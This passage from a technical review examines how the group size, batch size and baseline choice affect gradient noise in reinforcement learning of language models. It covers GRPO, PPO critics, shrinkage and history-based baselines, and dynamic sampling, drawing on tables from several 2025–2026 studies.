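| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Between 128 and 1,024 prompts, the number of completions the model needed did not change by more than the spacing between accuracy checks. The time fell by 29% because the chips generate text more efficiently in large batches. Beyond 1,024 prompts, the model needed 60% more completions, which outweighed the gain in speed. The learning rate had to rise with the batch size. With 256 prompts and the learning rate for 128, the run used 67% more completions and took 16.9 hours.

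Li, Wang and colleagues also recorded the norm of the estimated gradient. If the estimate is nearly all noise, its norm should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size, a slope of −0.5 on logarithmic axes. The slope was −0.468 between 64 and 1,024 prompts. The curve flattened at the top of the range. Doubling the batch from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts multiplied the norm by 0.823, compared with the 0.707 expected from pure noise.

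This flattening gives a rough estimate of the noise scale. The expected squared norm is ‖g‖² plus the MSE, and doubling the batch halves only the MSE. If doubling multiplies the norm by 0.823, the MSE at 2,048 prompts was about 1.8 times the squared gradient, which puts the noise scale near 30,000 completions. The same value predicts a slope of −0.46 for the smaller batches, close to the measured one. Used as a critical batch size, it predicts that the two largest batches need about 50% and 100% more completions than 128 prompts do, but in the sweep both needed 60% more. The estimate uses median norms in place of root mean squares and doesn't account for the runs being at different points in training, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. Even so, an update from 128 prompts would be about 80 degrees off the true gradient.

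The sweep alone doesn't show whether prompts or completions cause the noise, because with K fixed at 8, all three terms of the formula shrink in proportion to 1/B, and the slope would be the same whichever term was largest. Li, Wang and colleagues also compared settings with the same total number of completions. They compared 128 prompts with eight completions each to 64 prompts with sixteen, and 256 prompts with eight to 128 with sixteen. Within each pair, the learning curves and gradient norms were similar when plotted against the number of completions. They conclude that, for the group sizes they tested, the total number of completions is the relevant batch size.

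These pairs cover only a factor of two in K, and the training prompts may have been unusually alike, because Li, Wang and colleagues removed problems that the model always or never solved and preferred those with a success rate near one half. They also counted only completions from groups with mixed rewards, so two runs with equal counts may have generated different numbers of completions. For a prompt with p = 0.1, all rewards are identical in 43% of groups of eight completions but only 19% of groups of sixteen.

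The limit on useful batch size can also be far below the noise scale. Li, Quan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with batches of 512 to 8,192 completions, split each batch equally across eight updates, and scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. To reach 15% accuracy, the batch of 4,096 needed 1.4 times as many completions as the batch of 512 at the lowest learning rate and 2.3 times as many at the highest. The implied critical batch size fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000 completions as the learning rate rose. The noise scale was 60 to 2,000 times the number of completions used in each update, so the error in the gradient estimate was roughly 8 to 45 times as long as the gradient.

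Their explanation is that, under the square-root rule, a large batch takes fewer but longer steps, and curvature cancels more of the gain from longer steps. McCandlish and colleagues avoided this by assuming the best learning rate for every batch size. Gradient noise is therefore a reason to average over more completions, but a larger batch may not use them efficiently.

### Evidence for covering more prompts

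When the baseline does not come from the group, the three-term formula loses its last term, and one completion per prompt gives the lowest MSE. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* proves that the same holds for each direction in parameter space separately. Repeating prompts therefore cannot reduce the variance under any fixed weighting of directions. This matters because Adam, unlike the MSE, gives some directions more weight than others.

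The paper also tests the prediction on a model with 7 billion parameters. At several points in training, it compares the variance of the gradient estimate when N completions come from N prompts, one each, with the variance when they come from N/8 prompts, eight each. Eight completions per prompt gave the higher variance every time. The gap was larger on a mixture of domains than on mathematics alone, as one would expect if gradients differ more in direction between prompts from different domains.

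General-purpose training gives developers a serious reason to sample more prompts, because each update has to represent every domain, such as mathematics, code and tool use. With 1,024 completions per update and a group size of 64, an update covers only 16 prompts, and a domain that makes up a tenth of the data would be missing from 19% of updates.

### How the baseline reconciles the two views

In the comparison of one completion per prompt with eight, every prompt had a baseline computed from eight additional completions generated in advance. This kept baseline quality equal between the two conditions, as a test of prompt diversity requires. But it also removed the baseline error, so one completion per prompt was bound to do better, and the result is not evidence that GRPO users should make groups smaller.

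The equal budgets also excluded the completions used for the baselines. Sampling one completion from each of N prompts requires another 8N completions for the baselines, or 9N in total. Sampling eight completions from each of N/8 prompts requires another N, or 2N in total. The condition with the lower variance therefore used 4.5 times as many completions as the other. Predicting the baseline with little compute, as the paper's method aims to do, would remove the need for these extra completions.

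Wei and colleagues found both patterns in a single study. With 4,096 completions per update, sixteen completions per prompt was at or near the best choice when the baseline came from the group, compared with one per prompt when it came from a separate value model. They judged each choice by the expected cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, so the formula seems to apply to the estimate's direction as well as its MSE.

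For GRPO, the decision depends on the ratio of c₃ to c₁. Gong and colleagues measured this ratio on five tasks after 150 training steps. Because c₁ is small and hard to estimate, they used 3,200 prompts with 3,200 completions each, except on DAPO-Math-17k, a collection of competition problems, where they used 640 prompts with 640 completions each. The last two columns of the table follow from the three-term formula and their measurements.

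| Task | c₃/c₁ | Best group size | Share of MSE due to prompts at K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base conversion | 6.97 | 3.6 | 49% |
| Decimal arithmetic | 28.20 | 6.3 | 20% |
| Prime factorisation | 40.87 | 7.4 | 14% |
| GSM8K | 290.93 | 18.1 | 2.2% |
| DAPO-Math-17k | 507.31 | 23.5 | 1.3% |

On the two mathematics benchmarks, the completions and the estimated baseline cause about 98% of the error, which agrees with Bansal and colleagues. On base conversion, the choice of prompts causes about half of the error. The best group size therefore varies by task, from about 4 to 24.

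The increase in MSE from a poorly chosen group size varies even more. The next table gives the MSE for a fixed total number of completions, relative to the MSE at the best whole-number group size for each task.

| Group size (K) | Base conversion | DAPO-Math-17k |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.19 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.21 |
| 8 | 1.19 | 1.06 |
| 24 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 5.18 | 1.04 |

The DAPO-Math-17k curve is nearly flat above K = 8, and any group size from 8 to 64 comes within 6% of the minimum. The base-conversion curve rises steeply, and a group size of 64 makes the error more than five times its minimum. The split therefore matters much more for base conversion than for competition mathematics, and a researcher who worked on only one of them could misjudge how much it matters in general.

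The same ratios explain the other experiments. Going from eight to sixteen completions per prompt, with the total number of completions fixed, would reduce the MSE by 5% on DAPO-Math-17k but raise it by 45% on base conversion. Li, Wang and colleagues drew their problems from DAPO-Math-17k, so the formula predicts the close match they saw. With exact baselines, using eight completions per prompt instead of one is certain to raise the MSE, but the increase would be only 1.3% on DAPO-Math-17k, compared with 82% on base conversion.

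Completion length may account for much of the difference between tasks, since longer completions tend to raise c₂ and c₃. A base conversion takes a few lines, while a competition problem can take thousands of tokens. If the gradients of individual prompts don't grow as quickly, the split between prompts and completions per prompt matters less with longer reasoning, as long as groups don't become very small.

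Gong and colleagues computed these ratios from only the last four of the model's 28 transformer blocks, and early blocks might show a different balance between prompts and completions. They also tested only models of 1.5 billion parameters, or 7 billion for DAPO-Math-17k.

### Results from whole training runs

Zhou and colleagues call the best group size universal, meaning that it depends on the training data and the model but not on the training budget or the number of updates. The formula supports this for a single update, but c₁ and c₃ can change over a run as the model learns. Gong and colleagues observed that the best group size for the first update tends to be too large for later ones.

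*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips to train three models with 32 to 1,024 prompts per update and 8 to 2,048 completions per prompt. With 32 prompts per update, the best number of completions per prompt also depended on the total compute budget. It rose as the budget grew and levelled off at 512 on easier problems. This result alone doesn't show that sampling more completions per prompt is better than sampling more prompts, because more completions per prompt also meant a larger batch.

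Cheng and colleagues therefore also fixed the total at 8,192 completions per update and varied only how many prompts they were divided among. On easier problems, short runs did best with more prompts and long runs with more completions per prompt. On hard problems, the best number of completions per prompt rose, fell and rose again as training went on. The three-term formula predicts neither pattern if its constants stay the same.

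One explanation is overfitting, which a formula for gradient error doesn't cover. The easier set contained about 6,000 problems, so a run with 1,024 prompts per update goes through all of them about every six updates. Cheng and colleagues argue that this repetition causes long runs with many prompts per update to overfit. A long run with fewer prompts per update repeats each problem less often. Cheng and colleagues recommend covering more prompts when the model will see each problem only once.

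Their other explanation is interference, in which an update that helps with one problem makes the model worse at another. They compared success rates on individual training problems after runs with 8 and 128 completions per prompt at equal compute. Improvement was less even across problems with 8 completions. The model learned to solve some problems reliably but stopped solving others, even though it had initially solved each of the easier problems 30% to 60% of the time.

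This complicates the case for covering more prompts, because it makes differences between problems a reason to sample more completions per prompt. But Cheng and colleagues compared small groups and many updates with large groups and few updates, so the more even results could come from the larger total batch as well as from the larger groups. Testing interference with N and the number of updates held fixed would separate the two effects.

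### Adapting the group size during training

If the best group size depends on the task and changes during training, it can be measured along the way. Gong and colleagues draw a separate pilot sample at the start, after 25 updates, after 50, and then every 50 updates. They use each pilot sample to estimate c₁ and c₃, then choose K and adjust the number of prompts to keep the total budget fixed.

Errors in estimating c₁ strongly affect the group size because c₁ is small and is in the denominator. The natural estimate compares the average gradients of different prompts, but those averages also differ because each comes from only a few completions. With k completions per pilot prompt, this sampling noise adds c₂/k + c₃/(k(k − 1)) to the estimate. For DAPO-Math-17k and k = 8, the estimate of c₁ would be about 78 times too large on average, and the resulting group size would be about 4 instead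 of 24.

One can subtract this bias, but the corrected estimate is so noisy that it can be zero or negative. When c₁ is very small, this happens almost half the time, and the rule then picks the largest group size allowed. Gong and colleagues instead add a penalty for uncertainty to the estimated MSE of each candidate group size. The penalty grows with K when c₁ is poorly known, so a chance underestimate no longer leads to enormous groups. In 27 of 30 combinations of pilot prompts and completions, this rule gave a lower average MSE than both simpler rules.

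They then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics and tested it on ten benchmarks. The table shows the average accuracies next to the MSE that the formula predicts from the measured DAPO-Math-17k ratios.

| Group size | Predicted MSE, relative to the best | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.21 | 40.81% |
| 8 | 1.06 | 43.68% |
| 16 | 1.01 | 44.20% |
| 32 | 1.00 | 41.39% |
| 64 | 1.04 | 44.47% |
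| Adaptive | – | 45.14% |

The adaptive method had the highest average and came first on six of the ten benchmarks, but its average was only 0.67 percentage points above that of the best fixed size. Going from 16 to 32 completions lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and going to 64 raised it by 3.1, although the predicted errors at these sizes are almost the same. The ratios come from a different model, but no smooth curve with a single minimum would produce this pattern. The most likely cause is variation between training runs, and if that amounts to two or three points, a lead of 0.67 is weak evidence that the adaptive method is better.

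The results on smaller tasks are more convincing because Gong and colleagues averaged them over five random seeds. The adaptive method generally had the highest accuracy throughout training on GSM8K and the synthetic puzzles, and it had the highest average pass rate on all three programming benchmarks.

The pilot samples added between 7.03% and 10.33% to the training time. A run with a fixed group size could use that time for more updates, and might then match the adaptive method on competition mathematics, where most group sizes are nearly equivalent. The adaptive method makes more sense for a new task, since finding the best fixed size by trial and error takes several complete runs.

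### Measurements that would settle the question

For large models and mixed tasks, the main unknown is the size of c₁ relative to c₂ and c₃, measured over all parameters and at several stages of training. One could estimate c₁ without the bias from small groups by splitting each prompt's completions into two halves and estimating a gradient from each half. The expected inner product of two such estimates is c₁ + ‖g‖² if they come from the same prompt and ‖g‖² if they come from different prompts, so the difference is c₁. A precise estimate would still take many prompts.

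The comparison of one completion per prompt with eight can provide the same information if researchers report the ratio of the two variances. If the baselines are accurate and the variance with eight completions per prompt is R times the variance with one, then c₁/c₂ is (R − 1)/(8 − R). If c₃ is also close to c₂, as Gong and colleagues found, the best group size for GRPO would be about 9 when R is 1.1 and about 5 when R is 1.5.

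On mixed tasks, researchers would need to know this ratio for each domain as well as for the whole mixture. Small groups are better for short tasks with a low ratio, while large groups are acceptable for long reasoning tasks, so a single group size could be a poor choice for some domains even if it suits the average. Researchers should also measure the errors after Adam's rescaling, because the formula doesn't account for that step.

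Training runs would still be needed to confirm the effect on accuracy. The most useful experiment would fix N and the number of updates, vary K from 2 to 64, and repeat each setting with several random seeds, both on a single domain and on a mixture. Fixing N removes the need to retune the learning rate for batch size, and repeating the runs would show whether differences of less than one point are real.

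## Whether a better baseline can replace extra completions

With four completions and a success rate of 0.25, the group mean has a standard error of 0.22, almost as large as the success rate. Several research groups therefore see the group mean as the weak part of the gradient estimate when K is small. They propose improving the baseline without more sampling, using other prompts in the batch, earlier results for the same prompt, or the model's internal states.

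### How much a perfect baseline could save

If a baseline b misses the expected reward μ, the error b − μ multiplies the completion's score and adds noise. Suppose b doesn't depend on the completion, and the squared length of the score is uncorrelated with the reward. Then the extra noise per completion is E[(b − μ)²] E‖s‖², on top of the Var(r) E‖s‖² that would remain with an exact baseline. So

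baseline error / completion error = E[(b − μ)²] / Var(r).

For the leave-one-out baseline, the ratio is about 1/(K − 1), consistent with the three-term formula and the constants Gong and colleagues measured.

A perfect baseline would therefore remove half of the error within prompts at K = 2, a quarter at K = 4, an eighth at K = 8 and 1.6% at K = 64. No method that assigns one baseline to the whole prompt can remove more than this, as long as the two assumptions roughly hold.

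A good baseline can also save compute indirectly, because it allows smaller groups and therefore more prompts. With the constants measured on DAPO-Math-17k, switching from eight completions per prompt with a leave-one-out baseline to one completion with a perfect baseline would cut the total MSE by 13.5%, equivalent to about 16% more sampling. On base conversion, where gradients differ much more between prompts, the same change would halve the MSE.

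### Shrinking towards the batch mean

In the 1950s the statistician Charles Stein found a better way to estimate three or more averages from normally distributed data than using each sample average as it stands. Pulling all the sample averages part of the way towards a common point gives a lower expected total squared error, whatever the true averages are. This result, known as Stein's paradox, holds even if the averages have nothing to do with each other. Pulling them together helps because sample averages are more spread out than the true ones, and the highest and lowest are usually extreme partly by chance.

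Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Variance*, apply the idea to baselines. Their baseline is

b = (1 − w) × (mean reward of the prompt's other completions) + w × (mean reward of the other prompts).

Stein's theorem doesn't apply directly to rewards of 0 and 1 because they aren't normally distributed, so Zeng and colleagues derive the best weight separately. For a large batch it is w = v/(v + d), where v is the average variance of the leave-one-out mean and d is the variance of the true success rates across prompts. The baseline gives more weight to the batch mean when groups are small, because v is then large, and more to the group mean when prompts differ a lot in difficulty, because d is then large.

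For example, suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.25 and half have 0.75, with four completions each. The reward variance is 0.1875 for every prompt, so v = 0.1875/3 = 0.0625. Each success rate is 0.25 from the mean of 0.5, so d = 0.25² = 0.0625, and w = 0.5. If the other three completions for a prompt are all wrong, the fourth's baseline moves from 0 to 0.25.

On the prompts with p = 0.25, the new baseline averages 0.375, which is too high. But its standard deviation falls from 0.25 to 0.125, and its mean squared error falls by half, to 0.031. This reduces the error within prompts by 12.5%, half the reduction a perfect baseline would give.

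The gradient stays unbiased even though the baseline is a biased estimate of the success rate, because the baseline doesn't depend on the completion's own reward. Both means leave that reward out, and Zeng and colleagues estimate w only from the other prompts.

They compared baselines by training a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K for 500 steps, with 64 questions per update and five random seeds. The table gives the final accuracy of the shrinkage baseline, the better of two group-mean methods (GRPO and RLOO), and the better of two batch-mean methods.

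| Completions per prompt | Shrinkage | Group mean | Batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.2% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| 4 | 57.3% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| 8 | 58.9% | 58.3% | 57.8% |

The shrinkage baseline scored highest in every comparison, by less than one point over the next best baseline. As expected, the batch mean scored higher than the group mean with two completions per question and lower with eight. On larger models and competition mathematics, with four completions per question, shrinkage achieved relative gains of 2.3% to 5.5% over RLOO.

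Zeng and colleagues also report that gradient variance during training was 11.2%, 17.4%, 31.6% and 67.1% lower than with RLOO in four setups. The largest reduction is more than a perfect baseline could achieve, even with two completions per prompt. The comparison is between separate training runs, so part of the difference probably comes from the models diverging as they learn.

### Reusing earlier results for the same prompt

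Training usually goes through the data several times, so the model has often tried a prompt before. Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, keep running counts of right and wrong answers for each prompt, both starting at 1. At each visit they multiply the old counts by a discount factor, because the model has changed since the last visit, and then add the new results. They use the share of right answers in the updated counts as the estimated success rate.

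Suppose the discount is 0.5, each group has eight answers, and two are right on the first visit. The counts of right and wrong answers become 2.5 and 6.5, which gives an estimate of 0.28. If four are right on the second visit, the counts become 5.25 and 7.25, and the estimate rises to 0.42. The group mean alone would be 0.5.

Kim and colleagues describe their estimate as biased because it lags behind a changing success rate. This lag doesn't bias the gradient, since past results don't depend on the new completion. But the completion's own reward also enters the estimate, with a weight of 1/12.5 on the second visit, so subtracting the estimate shortens the expected gradient to 92% of its full length. Subtracting the ordinary group mean shortens it to 87.5%. However, the main version of the method also divides by an estimated standard deviation that depends on the same rewards, so the expected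 gradient is no longer just a shortened copy of the true one.

In the main experiment, they trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on DAPO-Math-17k, with eight completions per prompt and four passes through the data. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 26.6% with GRPO to 30.0% for the smaller model, and from 49.0% to 51.3% for the larger one. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the gains were 10.1 and 8.3 points.

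These are large gains for a change that could remove at most an eighth of the error within prompts. More than half of the 10.1 points comes from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, where plain GRPO scored only 12.7% and another method that reuses old completions scored 30.4%. The significance tests use four repeated evaluations, without retraining, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Kim and colleagues also chose the discount factor by comparing results on the mathematics benchmarks, although every value they tried for the larger model beat GRPO.

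Their explanation is that the method still learns from groups in which every completion got the same reward. The leave-one-out estimate is zero for such groups, but a baseline that includes earlier results differs from the shared reward, so the advantages aren't zero. If the method only subtracts a baseline, this doesn't add to the expected gradient. In the one-parameter model with p = 0.25 and K = 4, the estimate varies less between groups, because an exact baseline raises it from 0 to 0.0625 for four wrong answers and lowers it from 0.25 to 0.1875 for one right answer.

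Kim and colleagues also measured the baseline's accuracy. They sampled 128 extra completions for a tenth of the prompts to get reference success rates. With a discount of 0.4, their estimate had a lower mean squared error than the group mean for groups of up to 16. With little or no discounting it was less accurate, because the old results were out of date. The model returns to a problem after about 130 batches when each batch has 128 prompts.

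*Kernelized Advantage Estimation* (Gong, Ye et al., 2026) avoids the long wait by training on the same prompts for eight or ten steps in a row. Its baseline is a weighted average of the prompt's recent rewards, with less weight on older ones, a method called kernel smoothing. The average leaves out the completion's own reward, so the gradient is unbiased. But successive updates share their prompts, so the prompt error doesn't average out from one step to the next.

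The experiment with this method tested the ceiling directly, because it measured the errors of both the baseline and the gradient at the same checkpoints. The baseline's mean squared error was 64% to 73% lower than with GRPO, but the gradient's was only 5.4% to 8.5% lower.

That is close to what the ratio above predicts. For groups of eight, as in the accompanying training runs on MATH, the baseline causes an eighth of the error within prompts, so reducing its error by 64% to 73% should reduce the gradient's error by 8% to 9%. The ratio also works for a poor baseline in the experiment, that of REINFORCE++, which subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch. At an early checkpoint on MATH, the ratio predicts a gradient error 38% higher than with GRPO, and the measured error was 37% higher.

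Accuracy improved somewhat more than such small reductions in noise might suggest. With eight completions per prompt on MATH, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 41.5%, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. With four completions per prompt on DAPO-Math-17k, it was 44.5%, compared with 42.9% for GRPO.

### Predicting the success rate from internal states

A baseline from past results doesn't help with a new prompt. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* introduces POISE, a method that also works for new prompts. For each completion, it uses a linear regression on the model's internal values to predict the mean reward of the prompt's other completions. The inputs are averaged hidden states (the vectors passed between the network's layers) from the end of the prompt and the end of the reasoning, and a measure of the model's uncertainty about each token. The model already computes these values,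 so POISE adds very little computation.

The predictions were fairly accurate. In a test on mathematics problems, they differed from the mean reward of eight completions by 0.13 on average, even though that mean is itself noisy. With two completions per prompt, the leave-one-out baseline is the other completion's reward, which differs from the success rate by 0.375 on average when p = 0.25.

Predicting a completion's baseline from its own hidden states would bias the gradient, because the baseline would depend on the completion. POISE therefore samples two completions per prompt and predicts each one's baseline from the other's hidden states. On seven mathematics benchmarks, this method reached 50.1%, while a version that used each completion's own hidden states reached 40.7%. A version that read only the prompt, which is unbiased even with a single completion, reached 47.5%.

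For the main experiment, *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* trained two models on 92,000 prompts from six domains, with the same compute for every method. The table gives average scores on 17 benchmarks.

| Method | Completions per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| POISE | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

Comparing POISE with RLOO isolates the effect of the baseline better than comparing it with DAPO, since POISE and RLOO use the same number of completions per prompt. At K = 2, a perfect baseline would halve the error within prompts, so a lead of 1.6 to 1.7 points over RLOO is plausible. Besides using a different baseline from POISE, DAPO discards prompts whose completions all got the same reward and divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards.

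### One completion per prompt

A baseline that doesn't depend on other completions for the same prompt removes the need to sample a group. If it is as accurate as the group baseline, a fixed budget of completions reduces gradient noise most with one completion per prompt.

The simplest baseline is the batch mean. Its squared error is the variance of the success rates across prompts. In the batch with success rates of 0.25 and 0.75, this is 0.0625, the same as for a leave-one-out baseline from four completions. But success rates spread out as a model learns to solve some prompts reliably and not others. In the measurements on MATH, the squared error of the batch mean rose from about 0.6 times the reward variance after 10 steps to about twice the reward variance after 170. By then, the baseline's error caused more noise than the completions themselves. Consistent with this, Zeng and colleagues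 found that the weight w on the batch mean fell during training.

*BASIS* (2026) samples one completion per prompt. It improves on the batch mean by using information from across the batch to estimate each prompt's expected reward separately. It often beat other single-completion methods, helped prevent training from collapsing, and performed about as well as methods that sample several completions per prompt, with substantially less computation. The gains carried over to code, general knowledge and instruction following. For any such method, the gradient is unbiased if each completion's baseline is computed without that completion or its reward.

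Kernel smoothing also works with one completion per prompt. In *Kernelized Advantage Estimation*, plain REINFORCE improved and then got worse on both GSM8K and MATH, while the version with the smoothed baseline kept improving. It finished 14.9% ahead on GSM8K, averaged over five runs, and 6.6% ahead on MATH in a single run. REINFORCE with the same repeated prompts but no smoothing also got worse after its peak, so repeating prompts doesn't by itself explain the benefit.

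### Weighting rewards by the length of the score

The variance is lowest with the baseline b*, the average reward weighted by the squared norm of each completion's score s. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter studied this baseline in 2004. Using the expected reward μ instead is slightly worse, adding (μ − b*)² E‖s‖² to the variance.

Suppose the squared score of a wrong answer is twice that of a right one, perhaps because wrong answers are twice as long. At p = 0.25, b* is 0.143, and using it instead of p as the baseline lowers the noise of a single completion by about 9%. At p = 0.5, the reduction is 11%. Score weighting can therefore go somewhat below the ceiling, but not far with a length difference of this size.

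*OBLR-PO* (Huang, Sheng and Zheng, 2025) estimates b* for each completion from the other K − 1 completions, which keeps the gradient unbiased. This estimate is about as noisy as an ordinary leave-one-out mean because it uses only a few completions. It also requires the norm of each completion's gradient, whereas training software normally computes only the gradient of a whole batch.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters for 60 steps, with 128 prompts per update and eight completions per prompt. Their method gave the smaller model the best or joint best score on all five mathematics benchmarks. Its biggest lead over GRPO was 55.0% against 47.5% on AMC23, a difference of three problems out of 40. For the larger model, RLOO had a slightly higher average, at 49.7% against 49.2%. They also adapted the learning rate to the measured signal-to-noise ratio, and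 the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new baseline.

### Critics that judge partial completions

All these baselines leave the completion error in place, because they give every token of a completion the same advantage. PPO's value model, also called a critic, predicts the reward again at each token from the text so far. This lets it reduce the noise in two ways.

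One way to use a critic's reward prediction is as a baseline for the next token. Suppose the model makes a fatal mistake halfway through a solution of 10,000 tokens. With a prompt-level baseline, all 10,000 tokens get the same negative advantage. A good critic predicts a reward near zero from the mistake onwards, so the last 5,000 tokens get an advantage near zero and add hardly any noise. The gradient stays unbiased because the prediction depends only on text that comes before the token.

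The other way, called bootstrapping, replaces the final reward with one of the critic's later predictions. In the extreme case, a token's advantage is the change in predicted reward when the model adds that token. For a perfect critic, these changes are uncorrelated and their variances add up to Var(r). If every token score has length c, the noise is roughly c² Var(r), instead of c² T Var(r) for a completion of T tokens. In principle, a perfect critic could make the noise of a 10,000-token completion thousands of times smaller.

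No real critic comes close to that, and bootstrapping introduces bias. The critic's error after a token depends on which token the model chose, so it doesn't average out when multiplied by the token's score. For example, if the critic overrates confident phrasing, training will reinforce confident phrasing, and more completions won't correct the bias.

As a compromise, PPO usually combines the critic's predictions at different later tokens with the actual reward. In the experiment described above, a version of PPO with a token-level critic scored 49.3% on the seven mathematics benchmarks, slightly below POISE's 50.1%, so a critic's theoretical benefit doesn't guarantee better training.

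### GRPO and PPO at different batch sizes

Larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so the value of a critic should depend on the batch size. In November 2026, Wei and colleagues tested this in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They extended their approximation for the cosine between the estimated and true gradients to biased estimates:

expected cosine ≈ a / √(1 + ν/N),

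where a is the cosine between the average estimate and the true gradient, ν is the noise scale and N is the number of completions. More completions bring the cosine closer to a but never above it.

Suppose GRPO has a = 1 and ν = 4,000, while PPO has a = 0.9 and ν = 2,000. PPO's estimate has the better direction with 1,000 completions, where its cosine is 0.52 and GRPO's is 0.45, but GRPO's is better with 16,000, at 0.89 against PPO's 0.85. The two are equal at about 6,500 completions.

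Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics with three degrees of bootstrapping. At the first token of a long answer, the weight on the actual reward was 51% with the lightest bootstrapping, 14% with the middle degree and almost zero with the heaviest. The table gives accuracy averaged over five benchmarks and three training runs.

| Completions per update | GRPO | PPO, light | PPO, middle | PPO, heavy |
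|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 41.5% | 43.0% | 42.4% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 44.3% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| 64 | 44.9% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 45.9% |
| 256 | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.3% | 46.0% |
| 1,024 | 48.3% | 47.9% | 48.1% | 46.3% |
| 4,096 | 48.1% | 48.1% | 48.2% | 46.9% |

The critic helped when there were few completions per update, but GRPO caught up at around 1,000. Heavy bootstrapping did well in small batches and fell behind in large ones, as expected, because its estimates have low noise but high bias.

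PPO's lead in small batches comes partly from its critic and partly from training on more problems per update. PPO used one completion per prompt, whereas GRPO needed groups, so with four completions per update PPO trained on four problems and GRPO on only two. The critic was also given the reference answer and solution, but withholding them changed the average by no more than 0.3 points.

PPO, which uses a critic, compared better with GRPO when episodes were longer. In Pendulum, a simulated balancing task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook heavily bootstrapped PPO rose from 4 for episodes of 5 actions to 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. GRPO's noise scale rose from 13 for the shortest episodes to 533 for the longest. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, PPO with light bootstrapping still led at the largest batch size for episodes of 25 and 200 actions.

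In these simulated tasks, a critic used only as a baseline scored within 0.004 of one with light bootstrapping, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the benefit was therefore available without bias from bootstrapping.

Wei and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on computer terminal tasks, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens. With 512 completions per update, the two PPO versions scored 37.5% and 38.8%, and GRPO scored 32.9%. With 2,048, all three scored within 0.6 points of each other. These are single training runs, so differences of a point or two may be chance, but GRPO trailed by at least 4.6 points at 512.

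In small batches, PPO needed less compute than GRPO for a similar result, despite its extra model. On the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 completions per update reached 33.8% in 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO needed 512 completions and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9%. The 91 GPU-hours exclude about 50 GPU-hours of preparatory training for the critic, which several runs shared. Even with all of that included, PPO used less than half as much compute. With 2,048 completions per update, however, GRPO matched PPO's accuracy with 18% to 29% less compute.

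## Whether to give more completions to prompts with mixed results

Training software normally samples the same number of completions for every prompt, although a prompt the model solves half the time adds far more to the gradient than one it never solves. Some researchers therefore think this wastes samples, and want to use more of them on prompts where some completions succeed and others fail.

### Groups in which every reward is the same

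A uniform group, in which all K rewards agree, gives a gradient estimate of zero. A group is uniform with probability p^K + (1 − p)^K. For K = 8, the table gives this probability and the average number of completions needed to get one mixed group.

| Success rate (p) | Uniform groups | Completions per mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 43% | 14.0 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 104 |

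The leave-one-out estimate is right on average only because the zeros from uniform groups balance the estimates from mixed groups, which are too large. But uniform groups take as much compute to generate as any others. In timings from *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, generation took up about 76% of the time in a training step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 60% for one with 7 billion.

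### Discarding uniform groups and sampling again

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose completions all get the same reward and samples new prompts until the batch contains only groups with mixed results. One could object that this filter changes the training objective, because hard prompts rarely pass it.

The objection is wrong for the plain leave-one-out estimate. Let m be the probability that a prompt's group is mixed. The estimate averages to the prompt's true gradient gₓ over all groups, and uniform groups contribute zero, so the estimate averages gₓ/m over the mixed groups alone. The filter keeps the prompt with probability m, which cancels the factor 1/m. The expected update is therefore the original gradient g divided by the overall share of mixed groups, so it is larger but points in the same direction.

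By the same argument, dynamic sampling reduces noise only by generating more completions. If half of all groups are uniform, filling 128 places takes about 256 groups. Averaging all 256, including the uniform groups with zero gradients, would give an update half as long with practically the same signal-to-noise ratio. The benefit of dynamic sampling is that the number of mixed groups per update stays constant during training. In *RAGEN-2*, a study of models that act over several turns, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found that uniform groups became more common as the model improved. With a fixed number of prompts, fewer groups would then contribute to each update as training continued.

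The cancellation fails if the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as DAPO does, because the division already changes each prompt's weight. It also fails if the objective includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, since the discarded prompts no longer contribute to the penalty. Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that filtering after sampling saves the computation for gradients but not for generation.

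### The best split of a fixed budget

Another option is to keep every prompt and vary the group size. Suppose an update has N completions to divide among B prompts, with exact baselines. The error from sampling completions is

(1/B²) Σ σₓ² / Kₓ,

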